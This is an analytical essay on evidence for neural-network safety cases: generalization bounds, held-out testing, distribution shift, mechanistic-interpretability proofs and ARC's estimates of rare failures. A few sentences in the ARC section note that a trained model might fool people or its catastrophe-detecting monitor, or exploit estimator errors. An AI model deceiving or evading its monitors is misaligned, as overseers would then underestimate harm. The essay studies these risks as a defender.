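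Than and Phan offer an error bound for unmodified networks, calculated from the training error and from how the training examples spread over regions of the input space. For one large image network with a validation error of 20 per cent, they report a bound of 30 per cent. But their theorem can't be right, because it lets the model depend on the training data in any way at all. The memorizing program from the start of this section has no training errors, and the spread of the examples doesn't depend on the model. The theorem would therefore give the program a low error bound, even though it gets almost every new photograph wrong. The theorem needs some restriction on the model, such as a limit on its description.

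### What aviation regulators ask for

Objective LM-04 in EASA's guidance requires quantifiable generalization bounds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically meet it by combining extensive testing on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures or robustness guarantees.

EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) summarises a two-year project in which Airbus Protect and two other French organisations looked for practical ways to meet such objectives. The project reviewed the available bounds and tried out methods on three aviation tasks. Its findings on bounds are mostly cautionary. It lists misunderstanding them as a significant pitfall in developing a model, because some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalization. An applicant who chose the network with the better score on such a measure would tend to get the one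 that does worse on new data.

One of the project's targets is to find damage on aircraft from photographs with 95 per cent accuracy. To certify that accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, developers need about 15,000 fresh labelled images if they finalise the network before using them. If they instead apply the compression bound to the training images, and the network takes a million bits to describe, they need about 3.5 billion. A manufacturer can therefore produce a quantifiable bound that is too loose to be useful.

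### Comparison with a held-out test set

A held-out test set is data that developers keep away from training. When they finally use it, the model is already fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and L is zero. Developers can therefore ask how many held-out examples would give the same margin as a compression bound. With δ = 0.05, the answers are:

| Description of the model | Training examples | Margin added by the bound | Held-out examples giving the same margin |
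|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 10,000 | 4.6 points | 717 |
| 80 bits | 300,567 | 1.0 point | 15,400 |
| 1 million bits | 10 million | 18.6 points | 43 |
| 1 million bits | 1 billion | 1.9 points | 4,320 |

In the third row, 43 labelled examples achieve the same result as 10 million. A test set is nearly always the better choice if the only goal is to know a finished model's average error.

Experiments suggest the same. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. The certificates were tighter when a very small share of the data was held out, by as much as 27 percentage points on a collection of 792 examples. But the held-out bounds became tighter once about 10 per cent of the data was held out on the two small collections, and about 1 per cent on a third with 29,000 examples. On BeaverTails, the largest collection, the two bounds stayed within three percentage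 points of each other.

Defenders of the theory reply that labelled safety data can be scarce and expensive, and a compression bound lets developers use every example for both training and certification. They add that the bound stays valid when developers choose among many models after looking at the data, as long as the bits needed to specify the choice are added to the model's description length. Four bits are enough for up to 16 candidates. A test set gradually becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to pick the best model.

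The other reply is that a test result doesn't explain anything. A bound from held-out data depends only on the error and the number of examples, so a simple model and a complicated one with equal scores get equal guarantees. Wilson argues that compression bounds show why networks with far more weights than they seem to need can still generalize, because training favours solutions with short descriptions, and larger networks often favour them more strongly. Qiu and colleagues support this by measuring that, at the same loss, their larger models compress to fewer bits than their smaller ones. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, which correctly predicted that the model would start to memorize.

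This is a good reason to study the bounds, but a weaker reason to put one in a safety case, where an assessor mostly needs the number. An explanation would help if it gave grounds to expect good behaviour in conditions nobody has sampled, but a short description doesn't do that. For example, the bear detector that relied on snow used a short rule that was wrong even though it was accurate on the training photographs.

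### When use differs from training

All these theorems assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the certified examples. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues limit the certificate to one generator whose weights, method of choosing words, system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and mixture of user requests all stay fixed. If any of these changes, developers have to recalculate the certificate.

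Theory offers something under distribution shift, at a price. The simplest guarantee assumes a limit on how much more common any kind of input can become. If no input becomes more than k times as frequent as before, then

error in use ≤ k × error before

This follows because each mistake can count at most k times as heavily. When k is 100, a certified error rate of one in a million becomes one in ten thousand. If the coil's inputs were spread evenly from −1 to 1 and now fall only between 0 and 0.1, k is 20. Twenty times the earlier failure rate of 7.5 per cent is 150 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the network does nearly always break its 0.9-ampere limit in that range. No finite k exists if the new inputs include a kind that never occurred before, such as photographs with rain on the lens when no earlier photograph had any. Attackers who choose their own inputs can also make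 a rare failure as common as they like.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a less demanding result in 2010. They showed that a model's error in new conditions is at most the sum of three terms: its error in the old conditions, a measure of how differently the available models can treat the two sets of inputs, and the lowest combined error that any one of those models achieves on both. Developers can estimate the second term from unlabelled data, but they can't check the third without correct labels from the new conditions. In practice, they assume that some single model would do well in both.

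Zhu and colleagues offer the least doubtful guarantee. If developers have labelled examples from the new conditions that they did not use to choose the model, the bound no longer depends on the length of the model's description. With 10,000 such examples, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. But this guarantee is a held-out test in the new conditions, and developers can't run it until they know what those conditions are.

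A verifier's proof holds within its region even if the frequencies of different inputs change. Any claim that holds through such changes has to be based on what the weights compute, and a compression bound uses only how much space they take up.

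## Proofs built on reverse-engineered networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and the values its neurons take on particular inputs, as a programmer might study a compiled program without the source code. They then try to describe what the network does as an algorithm that a person can follow.

In the heating-coil example, one neuron raises the current once the input x passes −0.5. Above 0, the other neuron lowers the current faster than the first raises it. Nobody designed the neurons to do this, but anyone who knows what they do can see that the current must peak at x = 0, so checking that single point is enough to prove the 1-ampere limit.

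In larger networks, researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a crocodile's teeth or an opening quotation mark. A circuit is a group of connected parts that produces a particular behaviour. A circuit for closing quotations might contain one part that detects whether the opening mark was single or double, and another that copies the same kind to the end. Researchers usually check a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

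If this worked for a whole network, engineers would have parts with known functions to check, which would answer much of the objection about design intent.

### How a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can test them all and show how close any proven accuracy is to the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues trained the network 151 times from different random starting points, and the trained networks answered an average of 99.92 per cent of all inputs correctly.

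Each network has a single layer with one attention head and no ReLU neurons. The head scores each of the four numbers, converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and combines what each number contributes in proportion to its share. A separate path carries the last number in the sequence straight to the output.

Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one network and then confirmed the findings on all 151. A number's score depends almost entirely on its size. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. Attention to a number mostly makes the network more likely to give that number as its answer. The order of the numbers and the separate path have little effect. When the researchers deleted the part of the scoring that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

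The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. In the sequence 10, 52, 31, 50, the 52 gets about 92 per cent of the attention, about 12 times as much as the 50, and the other two get practically none. The sequence 51, 52, 51, 51 is much harder, because the three 51s together get 47 per cent. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

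### Turning the mechanism into a proof

A proof of this kind consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof is more compact when the program needs fewer operations.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and uses no understanding of the network.

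The "cubic" proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 52, 31, 50, the 10 and the 31 both distract from the right answer, 52. A mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone, so it's enough to check sequences with a single kind of distractor, such as 10, 52, 10, 50 and 31, 52, 31, 50. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and the distractor), assuming the worst-case order for each.

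The "sub-cubic" proofs consider only pairs. Because the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number, the program can group all small enough distractors together and assume the worst one in the group. It also replaces the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern that rises with the size of the number, and adds a limit on the difference between the two.

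| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how many separate numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, if the explanation is right. It falls from about a billion to about 8,000.

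The bound a proof gives can depend heavily on how it handles worst cases, as the averaging trick in the bottom row shows. Suppose one part of the network adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the last number is low and nothing when it's high. Another adds 5 when it's high and nothing when it's low, give or take 0.1 for other reasons. The lead is always at least 4.9. But a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −0.1, because it assumes the last number is high for the first part and low for the second. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way. The trick moves the second part's average for each last number into the first part before the program looks for worst cases, which recovers the 4.9.

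The reduction in computation would matter more on longer lists. With ten numbers instead of four, brute force would have to check about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation as before. Gross and colleagues also tried their method on 604 more networks with lists of other lengths.

Still, sampling competes well with proof if the aim is only to estimate average accuracy. If a network gets 99.92 per cent of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 98.7 per cent on its average accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence. Unlike sampling, the cubic proof can guarantee that the network's answer is correct on individual sequences. In principle, a designer could accept the network's answer on the sequences the proof covers and reject it on all others.

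### Compounding structureless errors

Every explanation leaves something out. In these networks, attention doesn't rise quite evenly with size, and the copying isn't perfectly clean. Gross and colleagues found no pattern in much of what was left over, and they call this problem "compounding structureless errors". These errors mostly cancel in practice, but without a reason why they cancel, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

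Suppose 1,000 leftover terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.01. The total shift is typically about 0.3 if the directions are random, but it is 10 in the worst case. A network whose right answer leads by 2 would then almost never make a mistake, but a proof that has to allow for the worst case would fail.

Depth makes this much worse because each layer receives the errors of the layer before. If each layer could at most double an error, the worst-case bound would grow about a million-fold over 20 layers, even if real errors hardly grew.

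Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network, where the attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. Simplifying the product of these matrices caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee trivial.

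They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability won't make worst-case proofs work for deep networks, because there would be no such reason to find. They mention estimating what typically happens as one alternative, but this means giving up certainty.

### Proofs for other tasks and larger models

Most transformers also contain layers of ReLU or similar neurons, which the largest-number networks lack. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains such a layer in a network that adds on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Each of the layer's 512 neurons acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and adding up the rectangles approximates the area that the network needs. The paper proves, without trying every pair of numbers, that the error of this approximation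 is at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on which of four curves is being approximated. The actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues say the gap exists because they don't completely understand how the network places its rectangles.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. A proof based on their explanation of how the networks worked certified at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took. It certified nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not work the way the explanation described. All 100 had been trained on the same task with the same method, so engineers can't assume that an explanation of one network will fit the next.

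Other researchers use verifiers to check the explanations themselves. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested whether circuits in small image networks give nearly the same output as the whole network for every input in a small region. Circuits that passed the usual check on sampled inputs met this standard in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Their new method finds circuits that always meet it and are only slightly larger. For one set of small photographs, though, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

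The largest model in this line of work is GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. Zhang and colleagues certified that attention heads in its second layer keep the same main target under tiny changes to the input in 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. Their search for counterexamples showed that up to 91 per cent might be stable. This claim is much narrower than one about what the model writes, and it again relies partly on sampled error estimates.

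An earlier study had identified two heads in the smaller GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. The method certified that one head kept its target on all 60 test sentences under changes of about 2 per cent of the distance to the nearest other word. It could certify the other head on only one sentence.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, aimed for exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. One circuit was meant to choose the right closing bracket. Early versions chose correctly on 247 and then 255 of 256 fresh prompts. The circuit got a whole fresh set right only after it had grown to include all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it barely simplified the model.

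Somani then changed the model instead, replacing an attention head with a short program and retraining only the weights that carry the program's output. The resulting three-connection circuit provably picks the right closing quotation mark, single or double, on 1,280 listed prompts. The proof also covers small disturbances to the circuit's internal values, which simply running the circuit on those prompts would not. It doesn't apply to the original model or to other prompts. Somani concludes that researchers must build models they can verify.

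This conclusion is sensible, and it changes the question. A developer who writes part of a network as a program supplies some of the missing design, so the argument no longer rests only on learned weights.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

These proofs are far from covering the models most people use. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that Gross's and Hadad's approaches still work only on small models, because proof and verification methods are hard to scale to modern transformers.

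Informal explanations can be given for larger networks than proofs can, but they are incomplete. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

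Researchers at leading groups disagree about whether to aim for a full account of how a network works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems on which it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in the same month that full understanding was still worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues have trained transformers in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits easier to read.

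Wu and colleagues hold that "any rigorous mechanistic knowledge of a model's inner workings should yield a guarantee". Hadad and colleagues expect that "as verification methods continue to scale, so will the reach of our approach". Sun and Toneva (2026) are more sceptical, objecting in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that "there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation".

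The optimists have a point about small networks, where verifiers have improved quickly. To justify the same optimism about a frontier model, they would need a way to deal with compounding errors, which faster verifiers alone don't provide.

### Whether an explanation is the right one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually happens inside the network, rather than a plausible process that would give the same answers. This is hard to establish partly because several explanations can fit. Sun and Toneva give the example of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network could sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or it could look for duplicates, and both methods always give the right answer. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms.

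In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point to two published accounts of networks that combine permutations (reorderings). Both accounts seemed valid but contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either one, and found a third explanation that accounts for what both teams had seen.

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on which examples they choose. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeating the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the parts that nearly always turn up. Suppose each subset leaves out any given example with 90 per cent probability, and a part appears in more than 95 per cent of the resulting circuits. If someone replaces five examples, a subset leaves out all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the search then gives the same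 result as before. The replacements can therefore lower the part's frequency by at most 41 percentage points, so it still appears in a majority of circuits.

In tests on image networks and GPT-2 small, the circuits became smaller and often more accurate. In a circuit for recognising crocodiles, for example, the method kept a feature for teeth and dropped one for birds. But a stable circuit can still misrepresent the network, since a search method with a consistent bias would produce the same wrong circuit every time.

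Compact proofs are less vulnerable to a wrong explanation than ordinary experiments are. Wu and colleagues require their program to give a valid limit whatever explanation it receives, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. When they repeated an earlier team's switching-off tests on a network that could not work as that team had described, the results still pointed in the same direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising for reasons like these, though Jaburi also worked on the proofs with Wu. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the proof may be at fault rather than the explanation.

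Uniqueness matters once engineers use an explanation to predict behaviour on inputs that the proof doesn't cover. For example, if a list that should contain the numbers 1 to 10 has an 11 in place of the 10, sorting it exposes the mistake, but searching for duplicates does not.

### What a network does and what it should do

A recovered mechanism describes what the network does, but not whether that is what engineers wanted. Suppose they needed the second-largest of four numbers but labelled every training example with the largest. Training would produce the same kind of network, researchers would find the same mechanism, and the same proof would show that it nearly always outputs the largest number, even though the network would be wrong for the job. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this limit by saying that their theorems can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification".

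Reverse-engineering can still help where nobody can write a full specification, because people often recognise a bad mechanism. If researchers examined the program that told bears from dogs and found that it was detecting snow, they could reject it without a formal definition of a bear. Reverse-engineering's most practical contribution to a safety case today is probably that it helps engineers compare the network with their intentions, including some they hadn't thought to write down.

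Innocuity, the requirement that nothing else in the network does unacceptable harm, is much harder to show. Finding a circuit that produces a behaviour doesn't show that the rest of the network does nothing. Before Somani changed his model, he had found two attention heads that seemed to determine the closing quotation mark. When he switched both off, the model still produced the correct mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it had another way to compute the answer. A dangerous behaviour could also have a second circuit behind it, and engineers who removed only one would wrongly believe the network was safe.

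A compact proof accounts for the second route because it assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This assumption also makes its guarantees very weak. To get a strong guarantee that a large network is harmless, researchers would have to explain nearly all of it or justify a less pessimistic assumption about the rest.

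## Estimating rare failures from the weights

A proof must cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, makes a milder assumption, that two quantities in a calculation are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this "presumption of independence" in 2022. If it holds, small leftover errors should mostly cancel. The result is an estimate, which may change if someone later finds a connection between the quantities.

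### Presuming independence

Suppose x varies evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Each has an average output of 1/4. If they were independent, the average of their product would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the weights show that the two neurons are never active together, so their product is always zero. An estimator that uses this fact can revise its answer from 1/16 to zero without running the network on any input.

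The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimators to work this way rather than generalise from examples. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer illustrates the difference by asking what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Someone who checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do would estimate 52 per cent. Winer's estimator starts at 50 per cent, in the absence of a reason to favour even or odd, and treats each number it checks as evidence about that number only. The same 1,000 checks raise its estimate by about two millionths of a percentage point. A 19th-century mathematician could have made this estimate without being able to prove the assumptions behind it. If some pattern in the numbers made 50 per cent wrong, ARC expects that someone could explain the pattern and the estimator could then use it.

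The approach has most to offer for rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* imagines a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds once in a million cases, and the structure of the network and its inputs makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one failure, which is infeasible. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, but the estimates would be rough because each condition would turn up only about once. Reducing the error to about 10 per cent on each would take 100 million samples per condition, which is still feasible.

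Multiplying the three probabilities gives the right estimate only if the conditions are independent. If a single kind of input triggers all three and occurs once in ten million cases, the true probability is at least one in ten million, a hundred billion times the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal the error, because each could still hold exactly once in a million cases. Warhead designers take the same risk when they multiply the failure probabilities of their safety subsystems.

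### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. ARC's matching sampling principle holds that a deductive estimator can always do at least as well with about the same amount of computation. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is a piece of advice π, at most about as long as the weights themselves. For every tolerance ε, the estimator then has three properties:

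- it takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)];
- it is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

Here x is the random input, E_x is the average over x, and c is a randomly chosen context, which amounts to a question about the network. Because c could be any of many questions, the advice has to describe the network's structure, whereas without c it could just state the answer.

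ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs a 1 for 49 per cent of inputs, where a simple calculation predicts 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, and the advice includes this fact, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

The principle is a conjecture, and so is the belief behind it, that any pattern too unlikely to be chance has a structural explanation. Even if suitable advice always exists, developers still have to find it. ARC therefore proposes a stronger version, also a conjecture, in which a second algorithm monitors training and produces the advice in about the time training takes.

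A more basic difficulty is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't checked resembles behaviour you have. But the principle depends on this word, because ordinary sampling would meet the other two requirements.

ARC hoped to replace the informal wording of its matching sampling principle with a formal condition. After N runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite by being very slightly more accurate than sampling. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof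 checker Lean. They consider this a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires less than the conjecture. That seems right, but the counterexample leaves ARC without a precise statement to prove.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main working method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method goes through the network layer by layer:

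1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Push them through the weights. Each neuron first forms a weighted sum, and the cumulants of such sums follow by algebra.
3. Push them through the ReLU. Treat each sum as Gaussian, with corrections for any higher cumulants on record, and calculate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
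4. Discard all cumulants above a chosen order K, since keeping them all would take too much work.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further layer, and report the mean at the output.

Suppose two neurons compute a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂) from independent standard Gaussian inputs, and a third computes ReLU(a − b). Both a and b have a variance of 0.341, so a − b has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. Treating a − b as Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329 for the third neuron's average output. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17 per cent too high. The error arises because a − b isn't Gaussian, since it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons are off. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

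Width also helps, because each neuron in a wide network adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two, and a sum of many nearly unrelated quantities is close to Gaussian. The presumption of independence enters in step 4, where discarding a cumulant means presuming that a group of neurons has no connection beyond those already recorded.

### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks like the three-neuron one. They used networks with random weights, 4 to 256 neurons per layer, and 2 to 12 hidden layers between input and output. To get nearly exact averages for comparison, they ran the networks on about 17 billion random inputs.

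At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had between a hundredth and a tenth of sampling's error. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The method's error grows roughly as the depth to the power K, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. When K is 3, doubling the depth multiplies the method's error by about eight.

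Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their method needs less arithmetic than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs, but the experiments with ReLUs agree with it. The method often takes longer to run than sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

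The results on rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test of whether the neuron's input exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. They allowed about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, guessing a probability of zero is more accurate than sampling for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. Sampling would need some 6 million runs to match that. Cumulant propagation remained more accurate than every alternative tested down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

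The theorems limit the average error over random choices of weights, so the estimate for one particular network could still be badly wrong. An assessor would need some other reason to believe that the network is typical.

Developers could also train a network to lower its estimated probability of failure. In ordinary training, a network learns nothing from a disaster that never appears in the training examples, but an estimate can still assign that disaster a probability. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues first tried training with estimates by having a network of width 8 imitate a random one of width 16. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Using the method for safety would also reward the network for any errors that make the estimate too low, so ARC wants estimators that stay accurate when networks are trained against them.

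### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest company AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer, using a fixed amount of arithmetic. They could use any method, including sampling.

The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, which is hard for cumulant propagation. The best methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed to submissions in October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

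In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) summarised the published Phase 1 entries with help from a language model. One team cut the error of the third-order cumulant method by 77 per cent, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a good sampling method on the same networks. The good sampling methods spaced their inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random, and many saved arithmetic by skipping neurons that never became active.

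The contest doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better estimator may exist. But it's discouraging that sampling won on random networks, which ARC regards as the simplest case. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on other problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random 3-SAT problem has, but none of those problems involves anything learned either.

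### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small trained transformers. They estimated how often a model would output a particular unlikely token next when its inputs were drawn from a precisely defined distribution.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values, and extrapolates from that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare output.

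Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works well when a search can find inputs that cause the failure, and the most worrying failures may be those that no search finds. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and explains how one extrapolation method can fail. The method splits the model's final internal state into two parts, one pointing towards the rare token and one containing everything else. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. A standard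 Gaussian variable and its square are also uncorrelated, although the first completely determines the second. If the two parts of the state are dependent in this way, many of the million combinations could never occur in the real model, and the estimate will be biased.

### What the weights cannot supply

An average failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. The random networks had Gaussian inputs, but a chatbot gets questions from people, and studying its weights won't show how many of them want help with homework. Winer accepts that developers have to measure this from samples. He argues that this is safe because training has shaped the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's questions that way. This is persuasive for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who choose their questions to cause a failure. With an estimate from the weights,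 developers could still recalculate the failure rate for a different mix of inputs without waiting for new failures, which they can't do with a test record.

The missing specification is a problem here too, because developers have to define a catastrophe. ARC suggests building the catastrophe detector from a team of language models that carefully investigate each output, but acknowledges that a cleverer model could fool it. In that case, even an accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would greatly underestimate how often harm occurs. Winer calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

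### Extending the method to trained networks

Cumulant propagation discards high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training can make some of them large. Suppose three signals in a network are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made the third equal to the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so a method that tracks only means and covariances misses the connection and estimates the chance that all three are −1 as one in eight, when this never happens. The third-order cumulant reveals the link. But a similar link among 20 signals appears only at order 20, and a layer of 256 neurons contains more than 10²⁹ groups of 20.

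ARC plans for the advice to specify which of these connections matter. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is still missing, is a rule for updating the advice each time training adjusts the weights. The advice might, for instance, describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts that this will work exactly as stated. By November 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights.

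Winer calls many of the ideas about structure "half-baked" and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. If ARC keeps failing to find good toy examples, he would consider that "a huge red flag".

He also explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no practical analysis of them could uncover a hidden failure. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it, so an assessor who receives only the finished network could not use the method.

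If the plan worked, it would avoid much of the objection about design intent, because the advice has to describe structure but nobody has to recognise a purpose in any part of it. ARC expects that the advice could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice, so an assessor could neither read it nor rely on a check of it. Confidence would have to come largely from the estimator's record on other networks. Researchers can build that record for small networks by sampling, since 17 billion samples should contain about 17 cases of a one-in-a-billion failure. Running a frontier model that many times for each kind of failure would be far too expensive.

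## Whether training obeys laws a safety case could use

Engineers choose the architecture, data, objective and update rule that produce a network's weights. If known laws connected these choices to what the trained network does, engineers could base a safety argument on the design of the training process, even though they didn't design the weights themselves.

Simon and colleagues argue that laws of this kind are beginning to appear. So far, these laws describe coarse properties of networks, such as average error.

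### The equations of training

Developers of a neural network already know the equations that govern its training, whereas scientists who study the weather or a living cell often have to infer theirs from observations. The update rule is the equation of motion for the weights, but it is hard to work out what billions of weights do when they all follow it at once.

For a single weight, this is easy. In the earlier training example, the three-neuron network's last weight started at −2, and each step halved its distance from −3. If h is the curvature of the error (the rate at which its slope changes), each step multiplies that distance by

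1 − ηh

In the example h is 0.5 and η is 1, so the factor is 0.5. With a step size η of 5, the factor would be −1.5, and the weight would jump from −2 to −4.5 and then to −0.75, getting further from −3 each time. Training converges only if h is below 2/η.

When researchers train large networks by computing each step from the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rises to about the same threshold, 2/η, and then hovers there. It stops rising because oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

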